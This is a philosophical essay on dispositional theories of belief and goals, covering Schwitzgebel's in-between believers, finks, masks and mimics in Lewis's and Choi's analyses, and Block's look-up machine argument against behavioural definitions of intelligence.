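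Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. If he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks in the right direction without thinking. Ashby Plant and colleagues reported in 2009 that unconscious prejudice against black people fell dramatically during Barack Obama's presidential campaign. But sincere judgements can resist evidence, and many liberals would be slow to give up Juliet's judgement if the evidence began to turn against it.

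He does accept that the frightened visitor believes the glass is solid. Her fear is a narrow exception, whereas Juliet's reactions include conclusions about who is clever and who deserves a good grade. This distinction seems right, because a visitor who trembled and also phoned her family to say goodbye would be in a different state from one who only trembled.

Philosophers have proposed several other descriptions of people like Juliet:

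| Who defends it | What Juliet believes | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman, Gendler | the races are equal | it ignores how she treats people |
| David Hunter | they are not equal | it ignores what she concludes on reflection |
| Darrell Rowbottom | it shifts between debates and the classroom | it cannot say what she believes while mowing the lawn |
| Brie Gertler | both | it is confusing until we add in which respects she believes each |

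Zimmerman argues that we don't respond to such people as we would to someone with the opposite belief. Suppose Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it on each of the next two days. Trying to persuade him that the bridge is closed would be pointless. Schwitzgebel agrees, but notes that we can still criticise Ben for stupidly thinking it was open. He would say that Ben *knows* the bridge is closed but only partly believes it, because knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. If he is right, Block's change from dispositions to capacities would describe something closer to knowledge than to belief.

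Schwitzgebel also argues on practical grounds against equating our beliefs with what we sincerely avow. On that view, Juliet can be sure that she has no racist beliefs once she has reached the right judgement, and he thinks this is too comfortable. He says that he himself values his family above his work, yet he leaves home early, returns late and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school. An observer who judged his goals by how he organises his days would conclude that he puts work first. His argument is a reason to use the word "belief" in a certain way, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that the nature of belief doesn't depend on which usage is good for us.

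### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that beliefs are very unlike personality traits. Unlike a hot temper, a belief has no definite way of showing itself, as Chisholm and Geach had stressed. Socrates drank from a cup he thought contained hemlock, though most people with that belief would not.

They accept that a few beliefs have something like a stereotype, because most people in a culture share the relevant desires. For example, people who believe it is raining usually want to keep dry. But someone who believes it is 6:30 in the morning may go back to sleep, leap out of bed to catch a train, or do something else if she is on a battlefield. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly connects with most people's desires. The only stereotype left for such a belief would be a disposition to say yes when asked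 whether he died there, if the person wants to be informative, and animals could not have that disposition.

Moore and Botterill compare the theory to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport. Such a definition reverses the explanation, because travel times depend on the distance as well as the vehicle. In their view, a belief is stored information, and the behaviour it helps to cause is evidence of it.

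Schwitzgebel's earlier work contains answers to much of this. The dispositions in his stereotypes already take desires into account. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there if she wants one. A teetotaller who throws the beer out still fits this disposition, because she doesn't want one. A stereotype also doesn't have to be a familiar pattern. Nobody may ever have considered whether Ed's bowling ball is full of custard, but we can easily say how a person who believed it would act and what would surprise her. Similarly, someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would infer that he didn't die in France, and would be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died.

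The custard example also supports Schwitzgebel's critics. We can work out what the believer would do only by combining our understanding of *what* she believes with guesses about her desires, so the stereotype seems to follow from the content of the belief. Schwitzgebel can reply that this is how we discover the pattern, and that having the belief still consists in fitting it. But he then has to explain why so many different dispositions go together, and stored information is an obvious candidate for the explanation.

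Moore and Botterill also deny that in-between cases favour dispositionalism. Suppose you can no longer recall that an old friend's name was Konstantin, but you can pick it out from a list. They say that you still have the information but have trouble retrieving it. Antonio feels sure of a higher power in church but does not defend religion in debates, and they think he has two conflicting beliefs. Ben, in their view, has a new belief about the bridge that does not control his old habit. They argue that a theory that describes all three cases as partly matching a stereotype would miss the differences between them.

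In 2002 Schwitzgebel listed several patterns in which a person has only some of the dispositions that go with a belief, including partial forgetting, self-deception and failure to draw an obvious conclusion. These patterns involve different dispositions, so it is unfair to say that his account treats them all alike. For example, a hint will help someone who has half forgotten a name but may only annoy someone who is deceiving himself. His critics add an account of what causes the patterns.

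Moore and Botterill complain that Schwitzgebel portrays representationalism as requiring a yes or no answer about every belief, but the two sides are closer on this point than they seem. Schwitzgebel had already conceded that this was a fault of metaphors such as the "belief box", not of representationalism itself. However, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) still counts gradual and in-between belief among the problems that representationalists face.

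### Judging and then acting

Another way to deal with the variety of actions is to deny that they are manifestations of belief. When a glass falls and breaks, the breaking manifests its fragility. The noise may wake a baby, but that is an effect of the breaking and not part of what it is to be fragile. Similarly, a dispositionalist could say that believing it is half past six is a disposition to *judge* that it is half past six when the question arises. Getting out of bed is then an effect of the judgement and of what the person wants.

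The fact that people with the same belief do different things is not an objection to this proposal. Neither are the cases of the Muscovite, the monk and the Weather Watchers, because all of them make the relevant judgements. The proposal also fits the idea that Harry's passing thought about plaid ties manifests his standing belief.

People often act on a belief without making any judgement, which is a difficulty for the proposal that belief manifests in judgement. A skater may steer around a patch of thin ice while talking about her holidays, and a dog can expect its dinner without judging anything in words. The proposal also implies that Juliet simply believes in equality, however she treats her students. A defender could say that belief manifests in something less demanding than judgement, such as relying on *p* as a premise, which Price suggested and which people may do without noticing.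 But this would be an inner event that we can usually detect only through its effects. Behaviour would then be evidence of belief and no longer part of what belief is.

### Who decides which dispositions count

If we define belief by stereotypes, we have to say what belongs in them. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel allows that a stereotype may come from everyday psychology or that scientists may construct it, and the two could differ. If psychologists found that spontaneous reactions predict people's conduct much better than their considered opinions do, they might give these reactions more weight. Juliet would then match the scientific stereotype for believing in equality less well than the everyday one.

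Everyday stereotypes also vary a little from person to person, but Schwitzgebel thinks people agree well enough about the central dispositions, just as they agree about what a typical chair is like. He offers his theory as an account of when we can properly attribute beliefs to human beings, and its implications for creatures unlike us are less clear. Rudolfo the alien matches our stereotypes closely because the story gives him normal human dispositions. If he never felt surprise, we would have to decide whether this was a gap in his beliefs or merely a fact about his species.

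Schwitzgebel lets the person describing the believer decide how close the match must be, depending on the purpose of the description. Suppose a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it for a test, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We can say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know whether she thinks Europeans arrived there that year. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best description changes. Similarly, the organiser of a debate can say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, while a black student warning a friend about Juliet's class can say that she doesn't.

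The same flexibility applies to excuses, but it is more dangerous there because we could attribute any belief to anyone if we excused every failure to act on it. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse when accepting it would make the generalisation less useful. We might excuse Ben for driving to the closed bridge once, when he was half asleep. But if he does it every morning for a month, saying "he believes it's closed, but he forgot" no longer helps anyone predict which way he will turn.

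## Conditions that create, remove or block the disposition being tested

If we excuse Ben for driving to the closed bridge because he was half asleep, we imply that he believed it was closed but that something kept him from acting on that belief. Physical dispositions can also fail to show, and philosophers have studied such failures mostly with examples about wires, glasses and poisons. They use these examples to challenge the simple conditional analysis, on which a fragile thing is just one that would break if struck. Some examples suggest that the conditional is not necessary for the disposition, and others that it is not sufficient.

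### Finks

A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. C. B. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to an "electro-fink", a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. While nothing is touching the wire or about to touch it, the wire is dead and lacks the disposition. But the conditional "if a conductor touched this wire, it would conduct" is still true, so the truth of the conditional is not sufficient for having the disposition.

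The device can also run in reverse. When connected to a live wire, the device makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. This wire has the disposition but would not conduct if a conductor touched it, so the conditional is not necessary for the disposition either.

Martin published these cases in 1994, after they had circulated among philosophers by word of mouth for years. Robert Shope had already described the general mistake in 1978 and called it the conditional fallacy. A philosopher commits it by analysing a statement in terms of a conditional while overlooking that if the if-clause came true, this might change whether the statement is true.

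Defenders of the simple analysis can question the timing of the reversed device. If it takes a moment to work, some current flows first, so the wire does conduct. If it works instantly, the case is so unlike anything real that we may not trust our judgement about it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis answers by choosing a response that takes longer, such as a current that lasts long enough to electrocute someone. A fast but realistic circuit-breaker can cut off that current partway through.

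Defenders of the conditional analysis might also say that something that would lose its fragility when struck was never really fragile, because its disposition to lose its fragility is part of its overall character. Lewis replied with the example of a sorcerer who watches over a glass and will instantly cast a spell to toughen it if anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but the sorcerer has done nothing to it yet, and the protective disposition is his, not the glass's. The glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that things that are exactly alike in themselves and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. On that assumption, the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, so a thing can be fragile even if it would not break when struck.

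Schlosser also reverses this story in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. If the sorcerer would make a plastic cup brittle as soon as something struck it, the cup would break if struck, but it is not fragile now, so again the conditional is not sufficient for fragility.

### Masks and mimics

An antidote can stop a poison from killing without changing the poison. Arsenic is disposed to kill people who swallow it, but a dose would not kill someone who also took the antidote. The dose still has the disposition, even though the conditional "if this person swallowed it, they would die" is false, so the conditional does not have to be true for the disposition to be present. Alexander Bird made this point with antidotes in 1998, and Mark Johnston had earlier described a fragile glass inside protective packing. The antidote and the packing are both masks, which,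 unlike finks, leave the disposition in place.

Masks also bear on Putnam's super-spartans, who feel pain but never show it. In *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), Schwitzgebel imagines a planet called PureWater, whose inhabitants have stopped soluble things from dissolving. Some of their sugar cubes acquire a membrane when they touch water, and beams of radiation knock stray molecules of the others back into place. If the super-spartans refuted every dispositional account of pain, he argues, PureWater would refute every dispositional account of solubility, even for sugar on Earth. This comparison answers Putnam's claim that pain implies nothing even about what people normally do, and answers it well. But we are confident that sugar on PureWater is still soluble partly because we know it has the same structure as ours. In Putnam's story too, we need to look inside people's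 heads to find out that they are in pain.

Things can also give a response without having the disposition. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Whenever the Hater of Styrofoam hears this sound, he comes and tears the dish apart. With the Hater nearby, the dish would end up broken if struck, but it does not seem fragile. The truth of the conditional is therefore not sufficient for having the disposition. The Hater is a mimic, and so is a grenade with a sensitive detonator, attached to an iron pot.

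| Case | Type | Has the disposition? | Would give the response? | The conditional is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with electro-fink | fink | no | yes | sufficient |
| Live wire with reversed device | fink | yes | no | necessary |
| Sorcerer's glass | fink | yes | no | necessary |
| Poison taken with antidote | mask | yes | no | necessary |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | mimic | no | yes | sufficient |

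Lewis thought that only the finks refuted the simple analysis. He blamed the other cases on careless descriptions of the stimulus or the response. If "poisonous" means "disposed to kill when swallowed without an antidote", the antidote case is no longer a counterexample. "Fragile" may mean "disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process", which excludes a man tearing up the dish. But some words for dispositions don't require a direct process. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills mainly by weakening people's defences against other infections.

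### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis proposed a more complicated conditional to deal with finks. With slight rewording, it is:

Something *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it has an intrinsic property *B* at *t* that meets this condition: for some later time *t′*, if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until *t′*, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together cause *x* to give *r*, and this cause would include every intrinsic property of *x* that contributes to *r*.

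Each part of the definition is there to deal with a particular problem:

- ***x* has *B* at *t*.** The dead wire would get what it needs to conduct only when a conductor touched it. It doesn't have that property yet, so it is not live.
- ***B* is intrinsic.** Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will have to deal with his very big brother. Having such a brother is not an intrinsic property of Willie, so the dangerous disposition belongs to his brother.
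- ***x* keeps *B* until *t′*.** The sorcerer would change the glass as soon as something struck it. We have to suppose that he doesn't, for long enough for the glass to break.
- ***s* and *B* cause *r*.** Without this requirement, *B* could be the colour of the plastic cup. If something struck the cup and it kept its colour, it would break, but only because of the sorcerer's spell.
- **The cause is complete as far as *x*'s intrinsic properties are concerned.** Suppose a cup would break only if it were both thin and cold. It is thin but warm, and the sorcerer would chill it if anything struck it. Its thinness would help to cause the break, but thinness alone does not make the warm cup fragile.

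By this definition, the sorcerer's glass is fragile even though it would not break if a hammer hit it. Let *B* be the microscopic structure that it shares with the other glasses from the production line. This structure is intrinsic, and the glass has it now. Suppose a hammer hits the glass at noon and the glass keeps its structure until a moment later, when a crack would have had time to spread. In the closest worlds where this happens, the sorcerer does not cast his spell, and the blow and the structure together break the glass.

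This is consistent because adding a condition can reverse a counterfactual, as soaking the match did. "If a hammer hit the glass, it would not break" and "if a hammer hit the glass and the glass kept its structure, it would break" are both true.

Lewis's definition holds fixed only the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Holding all of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed would be simpler, but a glass that did not change at all when a hammer hit it would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Holding its dispositions fixed would make the definition circular.

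Requiring an object to keep its causal basis does not help with masks. A glass in protective packing keeps its structure when a hammer hits the box, and it still doesn't break. Lewis has to say that its disposition is to break when struck *without packing*. Schlosser prefers to add a condition that the causal basis, the stimulus and the response are "otherwise independent", meaning that their only connection is that the stimulus and the basis would directly produce the response, perhaps destroying the basis in the process. If a sorcerer would coat a glass whenever a hammer approached, that would be a further connection between the stimulus and the response, so we have to consider worlds without it, where the glass breaks. The same condition excludes the case where tapping a pot sets off a grenade, because the tap breaks the pot only indirectly, through the explosion.

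It is less clear whether Schlosser's condition handles a glass that someone packed last week. He allows the response to depend on background conditions, as a match needs oxygen to light, and the absence of packing might be one of them. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with many. On their account, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which something strikes it. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because most of these situations do not include a sorcerer. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are infinitely many such situations,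 so it is hard to say what a proportion of them would be.

### Choi's defence of the simple analysis

Sungho Choi thinks that philosophers were wrong to give up the simple analysis. He and Lars Gundersen say that a glass in protective packing is *not* disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. The simple analysis gives the right answer about both dispositions, since the glass would break if someone struck it without the packing but not if someone struck it as it is. Choi also says that the styrofoam dish *is* disposed to break when struck while the Hater is nearby. We hesitate to call it fragile because "fragile" refers to what would happen in ordinary conditions, which don't include the Hater.

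This defence treats finks, masks and mimics alike, whereas Lewis needed a different device for each. Lewis would also find it hard to reject, because he argued the same way about masks. If a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck but an identical glass on a shelf is, then this disposition is not intrinsic. Yet Lewis's argument about the sorcerer relied on dispositions being intrinsic.

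Choi's view implies that whether a wire is live can depend on the machine beside it. Some dispositions do seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. For example, a key can lose its disposition to open a particular front door when the owner changes the lock. But it is harder to believe that a wire's being live depends on its surroundings in this way. *Teleological Dispositions* adds that if Choi were right, it would be hard to explain why so many people have found the counterexamples convincing.

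Choi also has to say what ordinary conditions are without making the analysis empty. If they are just the conditions in which nothing stops a fragile thing from breaking, the claim that something would break under ordinary conditions is trivially true of everything. Hájek accepts part of Choi's defence. In *Minkish dispositions* he argues that finks do not refute the simple analysis of explicit phrases like "disposed to conduct when touched", but do refute attempts to analyse everyday descriptions like "live" by the same conditional.

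### Finks and masks inside the thing

So far the interference has come from outside, but in people it often comes from inside. Randolph Clarke describes a strong man who has an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object. Clarke says the man is strong until he touches one, so his condition is an internal fink. Clarke's example of an internal mask comes from a childhood game of American football, when he broke clear and ran for the goal but dropped the ball on the way. He thinks he was able to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball stopped him.

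Choi replies that this reasoning would give things absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but its first contact with oxygen forms an oxide layer that prevents further damage. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but it flies. If internal masks were possible, we could equally say that aluminium is disposed to rust and birds are disposed to fall out of the sky. Choi concludes that a thing lacks the disposition when the interference is internal to it.

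Anthony Everett sides with Clarke, as does Ashwell (2010). Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones too, and that the main argument against internal ones fails if typical dispositions are not intrinsic.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, offers a way to distinguish Clarke's examples from Choi's. He points out that "disposed to break when dropped" describes a single disposition only once we specify the circumstances. A metallurgist might sort metal rods by whether they break when dropped at between 10 and 20 kelvin, and later sort the things in her kitchen by whether they break when dropped at room temperature. The same rod can belong in the "breaks" pile in the laboratory and the "doesn't break" pile at home without any change in its dispositions. Similarly, a bird can be disposed to fall in a vacuum and disposed to fly in ordinary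 air.

Kittle also notes that some dispositions require only an occasional response. A man may count as irascible if he loses his temper half the times someone provokes him. Suppose a boy counts as disposed to score if he scores in 30 per cent of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20 per cent of his runs. He can have both dispositions in the same circumstances. But if a bird must fly in 90 per cent of the relevant cases to be disposed to fly, a bird with that disposition can fall in at most 10 per cent of them, too few to count as disposed to fall. This approach seems better than excluding internal interference altogether, although it again relies on proportions of possible cases.

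### Beliefs and desires under test

Asking a question can create the belief being tested for, much as the electro-fink creates the disposition being tested. Suppose a woman has never considered whether 51 is a prime number. If someone asked her, she would notice that it is 3 × 17 and say that it isn't. The conditional in the assent test is true of her, but she doesn't seem to believe yet that 51 is not prime. In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which people already have, from mere dispositions to believe, which lead people to form a belief when the question arises.

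Lewis's reformed analysis does not capture this distinction by itself. The dead wire depended on an outside device, but the woman's skill at arithmetic is her own, and together with the question it would cause her to say no, so she is disposed to give the right answer. To deny that she has the belief, a dispositionalist must restrict how she arrives at the answer, perhaps by requiring that she remember it rather than work it out. Alternatively, the dispositionalist could point to her other dispositions. For example, she might say 51 if she had one second to name a prime number above 50.

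Philosophers disagree about whether a person can already believe something they have never considered. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, define a dispositional belief as information that is available for the mind to endorse, and they include many simple truths of arithmetic that a person has never considered. The disagreement matters little for "7 + 5 = 12", which most adults learned as children, but it matters more for sums that take some effort. There may be no sharp boundary between having an answer and being able to find one.

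Offering someone a bet can change the opinion that the bet is meant to measure. Ramsey compared the problem to measuring an electric field by putting a charge in it, which disturbs the field. Suppose a man's degree of belief that tomorrow will be dry is 0.8. If he bets £3 to win £1, his expected gain is 4 × 0.8 − 3 = £0.20, so he should accept. But when a stranger offers him the bet, he suspects that the stranger has seen a forecast, and his degree of belief falls to 0.7. His expected gain is now −£0.20, so he refuses. An observer would wrongly conclude that his degree of belief was below 0.75 before the offer.

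We could ask what he would do if someone offered him the bet and his opinion stayed the same. That gives the right answer, but it mentions his opinion, which is what we wanted to define. A definition like Lewis's would instead hold fixed whatever physical state underlies his confidence. It could not hold his whole brain fixed, because then he would not hear the offer.

Desires can also come and go with the chance to satisfy them. Someone who had no wish for cake may want some as soon as a waiter brings the trolley. This resembles the electro-fink. Owen has wanted to leave his job for years, but whenever another firm offers him a job, he feels appreciated and stops wanting to go, which resembles the electro-fink working in reverse. The nervous tennis player, who double-faults because he dreads doing so, is more like a mimic, because he does what a player who wanted to lose the point would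 do.

Panic can mask a belief. Rose and Schaffer discuss Kate, who has memorised the date of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. She is relieved to see the question, but the teacher announces there is one minute left, and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603" and feels she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she believed it all along, because the date was still in her memory and it was no accident that she wrote the right one.

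Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel found that most people said the characters in Kate's story and four similar ones *knew* the relevant fact, but only a minority said they *believed* it. When Rose and Schaffer made clear that they were asking about dispositional belief, most people said the characters did believe it. The surveys show that "believe" can mean different things to people, but they do not show which meaning a theory of belief should use.

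Kate's panic is inside her, so if Choi is right about internal masks, it removes her disposition to answer. Rose and Schaffer can say that the panic is outside the part of her mind that stores the belief, and that it blocks only recall. But this answer depends on a claim about how her mind is organised, which we could not confirm or rule out by watching her write.

Depression raises a similar question about desire. If a woman with depression stops accepting her friends' invitations, she may still want to see them but lack the energy to go, or she may no longer want to. If she misses them and is pleased when one visits, the illness is probably masking her desire. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some assumptions behind the usual objections to dispositional theories of desire.

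### Holding the inner state fixed

The reformed analysis preserves the connection between dispositions and conditionals by including an inner property in the conditionals. This matters for a glass that would break if struck while a sorcerer slept, but not if struck while he was awake. It may be a fragile glass that he protects when he is awake, or a tough glass that he makes brittle by casting spells in his sleep. Every conditional about when the glass would break is the same in both cases. The cases differ only in whether the glass already has the structure that would cause it to break.

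The same problem affects the reply that the Muscovite who thought Stalin was a murderer would have said so in Paris. A man who sincerely admired Stalin might have said the same there, after reading newspapers that changed his mind. To tell the two men apart, we need to know what each was like in Moscow. A liberal dispositionalist can appeal to their private thoughts. A dispositionalist who allows only outward behaviour must find some other difference in how they would behave or, if there is none, appeal to the causal basis of their dispositions.

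This concedes less to representationalism than it may seem. Lewis's definition requires some intrinsic property, but that property need not be a representation, so Rudolfo the alien could still have beliefs. The definition also leaves open whether the disposition itself causes anything. But under this definition, an observer who knew everything about how an agent would outwardly behave might still not know which dispositions it had. Choi's approach avoids this result because it uses only the simple conditionals. On his view, both Muscovites are disposed to praise Stalin in Moscow and condemn him in Paris, and we would need another way to say which of them already believes that he is a murderer.

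### Opposite dispositions and goals

Lewis noticed that his definition allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once. Suppose a glass has a structure *B* that would cause it to break if it were struck and kept *B*, and another intrinsic property *B\** that would make it lose *B* if struck, so that it stayed whole. The glass is then disposed to break when struck, because of *B*, and also disposed not to break, because of *B\**. One disposition has to be finkish, and whatever makes it finkish has to be intrinsic to the glass. Lewis thought this surprising but harmless.

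Owen has an inner state that would lead him to accept a job offer if the state lasted, and another that makes the first disappear when an offer arrives. On Lewis's definition, he is disposed both to accept offers and to turn them down. This conflict matters more if having a goal is just being disposed to bring something about, because Owen then has both the goal of leaving his job and the goal of staying.

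Owen's case is unlike the conflicts between goals that people often have. Someone torn between two jobs feels the attraction of both while she decides. Owen feels no wish to leave once he has an offer, so his wish to stay has nothing to outweigh. If we count only the disposition that would actually show itself, we would say that his goal is to stay, which doesn't fit with his spending his evenings writing job applications.

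Lewis's definition is in any case too broad to settle which goals an agent has. He accepted that an ordinary glass is disposed to astonish an observer by not changing at all when struck, because that is what it would do if it kept all its intrinsic properties. Almost any agent will have similarly obscure dispositions, and it would be absurd to count each one as a goal. A dispositional theory of goals therefore needs a criterion for which dispositions count. One plausible requirement is that the disposition organises what the agent does over time, as Owen's wish to leave organises his evenings.

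Even this does not fully determine Owen's goal. Perhaps he never wanted to leave and just wants other firms to want him. In that case he loses interest when an offer comes because he has got what he was after. Kittle's advice to specify the circumstances helps because the two explanations predict different behavior in other situations. If Owen learned that a firm would make him a flattering offer but could not employ him, he would still apply if he wanted the offer, but not if he wanted to leave.

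## Whether inner causes matter as well as behaviour

Suppose two agents would do exactly the same things in every possible situation, but very different inner processes would produce their behaviour. No test of their behaviour could tell them apart. If beliefs and goals are just dispositions to behave, both agents have the same ones. Many philosophers reject this because they think a belief or goal is something inside an agent that produces its behaviour, so an agent with the wrong inner process might not have that belief or goal.

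### A machine that looks up its replies

Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. His starting point was Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that we can say what makes a reply sensible. Slightly reworded, the definition he tested is:

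Conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks whatever.

He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition" so that the definition would cover people who are paralysed or only pretending to be stupid.

Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape each one in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine does the same with the conversations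 that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue like this for the whole hour.

Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument runs as follows:

1. If conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up machine has that capacity.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
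4. So conversational intelligence is not just that capacity.
5. An intelligent person could have the same capacity, so what the machine lacks must have to do with how it produces its replies.

Block called the conclusion psychologism. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence, which doesn't imply that only creatures like us can think. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then learned that their minds processed information quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent.

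Block also extended the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. Suppose a Martian's eyes work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures in black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so the Martian could see only finitely many series in a given time. If its other senses are similar, programmers could in principle list every series of inputs it might receive and record a sensible response to each. A robot with this list would act as intelligently as the Martian in every situation, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than the typing machine.

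### Too large, too simple or too limited

The list would be too long to exist. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary counterexample can refute it.

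Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot answer that Turing was not defining thinking. As McDermott (2013) explains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, they take Turing to have claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. This defends the test as evidence of thinking. But dispositionalists claim that having an attitude *consists in* having certain dispositions, so they can't give Block the same answer. They could say that the machine is too remote from anything real for us to trust our judgement about it, but Rudolfo the alien is remote too, so they would have to give up the support they get from his case.

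Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require the machine to avoid an explosive growth in the number of possibilities it must search. Block welcomed this as a concession because it restricts how the machine may work inside.

Block says that all the intelligence the look-up machine shows belongs to its programmers. Another objection is that the same could be said of any machine that people design. Block replies that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its designers gave it general principles for learning and solving problems. But if the look-up machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that very pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his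 own intelligence.

Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had no programmers and its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its information processing would still be so simple. He admits that he can't say how rich the processing would have to be to count as intelligent, and compares himself to someone who knows that a paper clip is not alive but has no theory of life.

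McDermott imagines scientists writing a program that models a human mind in detail. They then speed it up by automatic steps that work out its replies in advance, until only a table of replies remains. The result is Block's machine, except that nobody had to think up the conversations. McDermott argues that if we would credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too, so we can't dismiss the possibility that it is intelligent. Block could reply that the thinking happened when the table was made. A child who copies 17 × 23 = 391 from a printed table has not multiplied anything, even if a machine that could multiply produced the table.

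Hanoch Ben-Yami denies that Block's typing machine behaves as an intelligent speaker would. He argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example therefore supports a kind of behaviourism. People do more with language than exchange sentences. Someone who understands "salt" can pass the salt, and someone who understands "rain" can say when it is raining, but the machine can do neither. Block considered the milder complaint that the machine couldn't discuss the latest news. He replied that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, though Crusoe, unlike the machine, could recognise rain.

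The robot is harder for Ben-Yami to dismiss because it would pass the salt and remark on the rain. The only obvious fault in its behaviour is that it would have nothing to do when the list ran out. Block points out that people don't live for ever either, and the list could be long enough to cover a human lifetime.

### From intelligence to belief and goals

Even if the robot is not intelligent, it might still have beliefs. The argument above doesn't establish Block's claim that his machine has no mental states. Ramsey's chicken seems to have a belief about caterpillars, though it has little ability to reason. Extending the argument to belief requires a further premise about what goes on inside a believer.

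One plausible premise is that a belief is a single state that contributes to many different actions. The woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven looks for her coat at a quarter to and says "eleven" if a friend asks when it leaves. If she forgot the time, she would probably do neither. The look-up robot might do both, but because of two separate entries in its list. If an engineer changed the entry that produces the answer "eleven", the robot would still look for its coat at a quarter to. The robot doesn't see or hear this change, so it could differ from the woman in this way even if both would respond to their surroundings in the same way.

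A dispositionalist can reject this premise and say that the robot believes the bus leaves at eleven, however odd its inner workings. Schwitzgebel gives a stranger case in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. If belief consists only of outward behaviour, a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous as long as it always acted as if it did. His own theory avoids this result because it also requires dispositions to think and feel. On this view, a robot that never feels surprised to see a bus at midnight is at best a borderline believer. Block's argument is therefore much stronger against definitions of belief by behaviour alone than against liberal dispositionalism.

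It is also less of a threat to behavioural accounts of goals. A torpedo could, in principle, look up a rudder setting for every series of sounds it might pick up. It would turn when the ship turned and return to its course after passing noisy whales. By the definitions of plasticity and persistence, it has the same goal as a torpedo that steers by feedback. This is easier to accept than the claim that the typing machine thinks, because few people supposed that torpedoes think. To show that the look-up torpedo has no goal, we would have to add a requirement like Adams's, that a goal-directed system must represent its goal.

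### Dormitive power

Critics say that dispositionalists explain actions in the same way that a medical candidate in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* explains why opium sends people to sleep. He says that it has a "dormitive power", which is just a power to send people to sleep. If the woman's belief about the bus consists partly in a disposition to look for her coat at a quarter to eleven, then when we say that she looked for it *because* she had the belief, we seem to be saying only that she did what she was disposed to do.

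The candidate's answer does imply that the opium was responsible, and not the patient's heavy supper. An explanation in terms of belief is more informative, because a belief involves many dispositions. Once we know that the woman looked for her coat because of what she believed about the bus, we can also predict what she would tell a friend and what would surprise her. Even Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), who criticise dispositional theories in *Against dispositionalism*, allow that dispositions can help explain and predict. The fragility of glass helps explain why nobody builds cars out of it, and we can expect a conscientious man not to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they deny that such explanations describe the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

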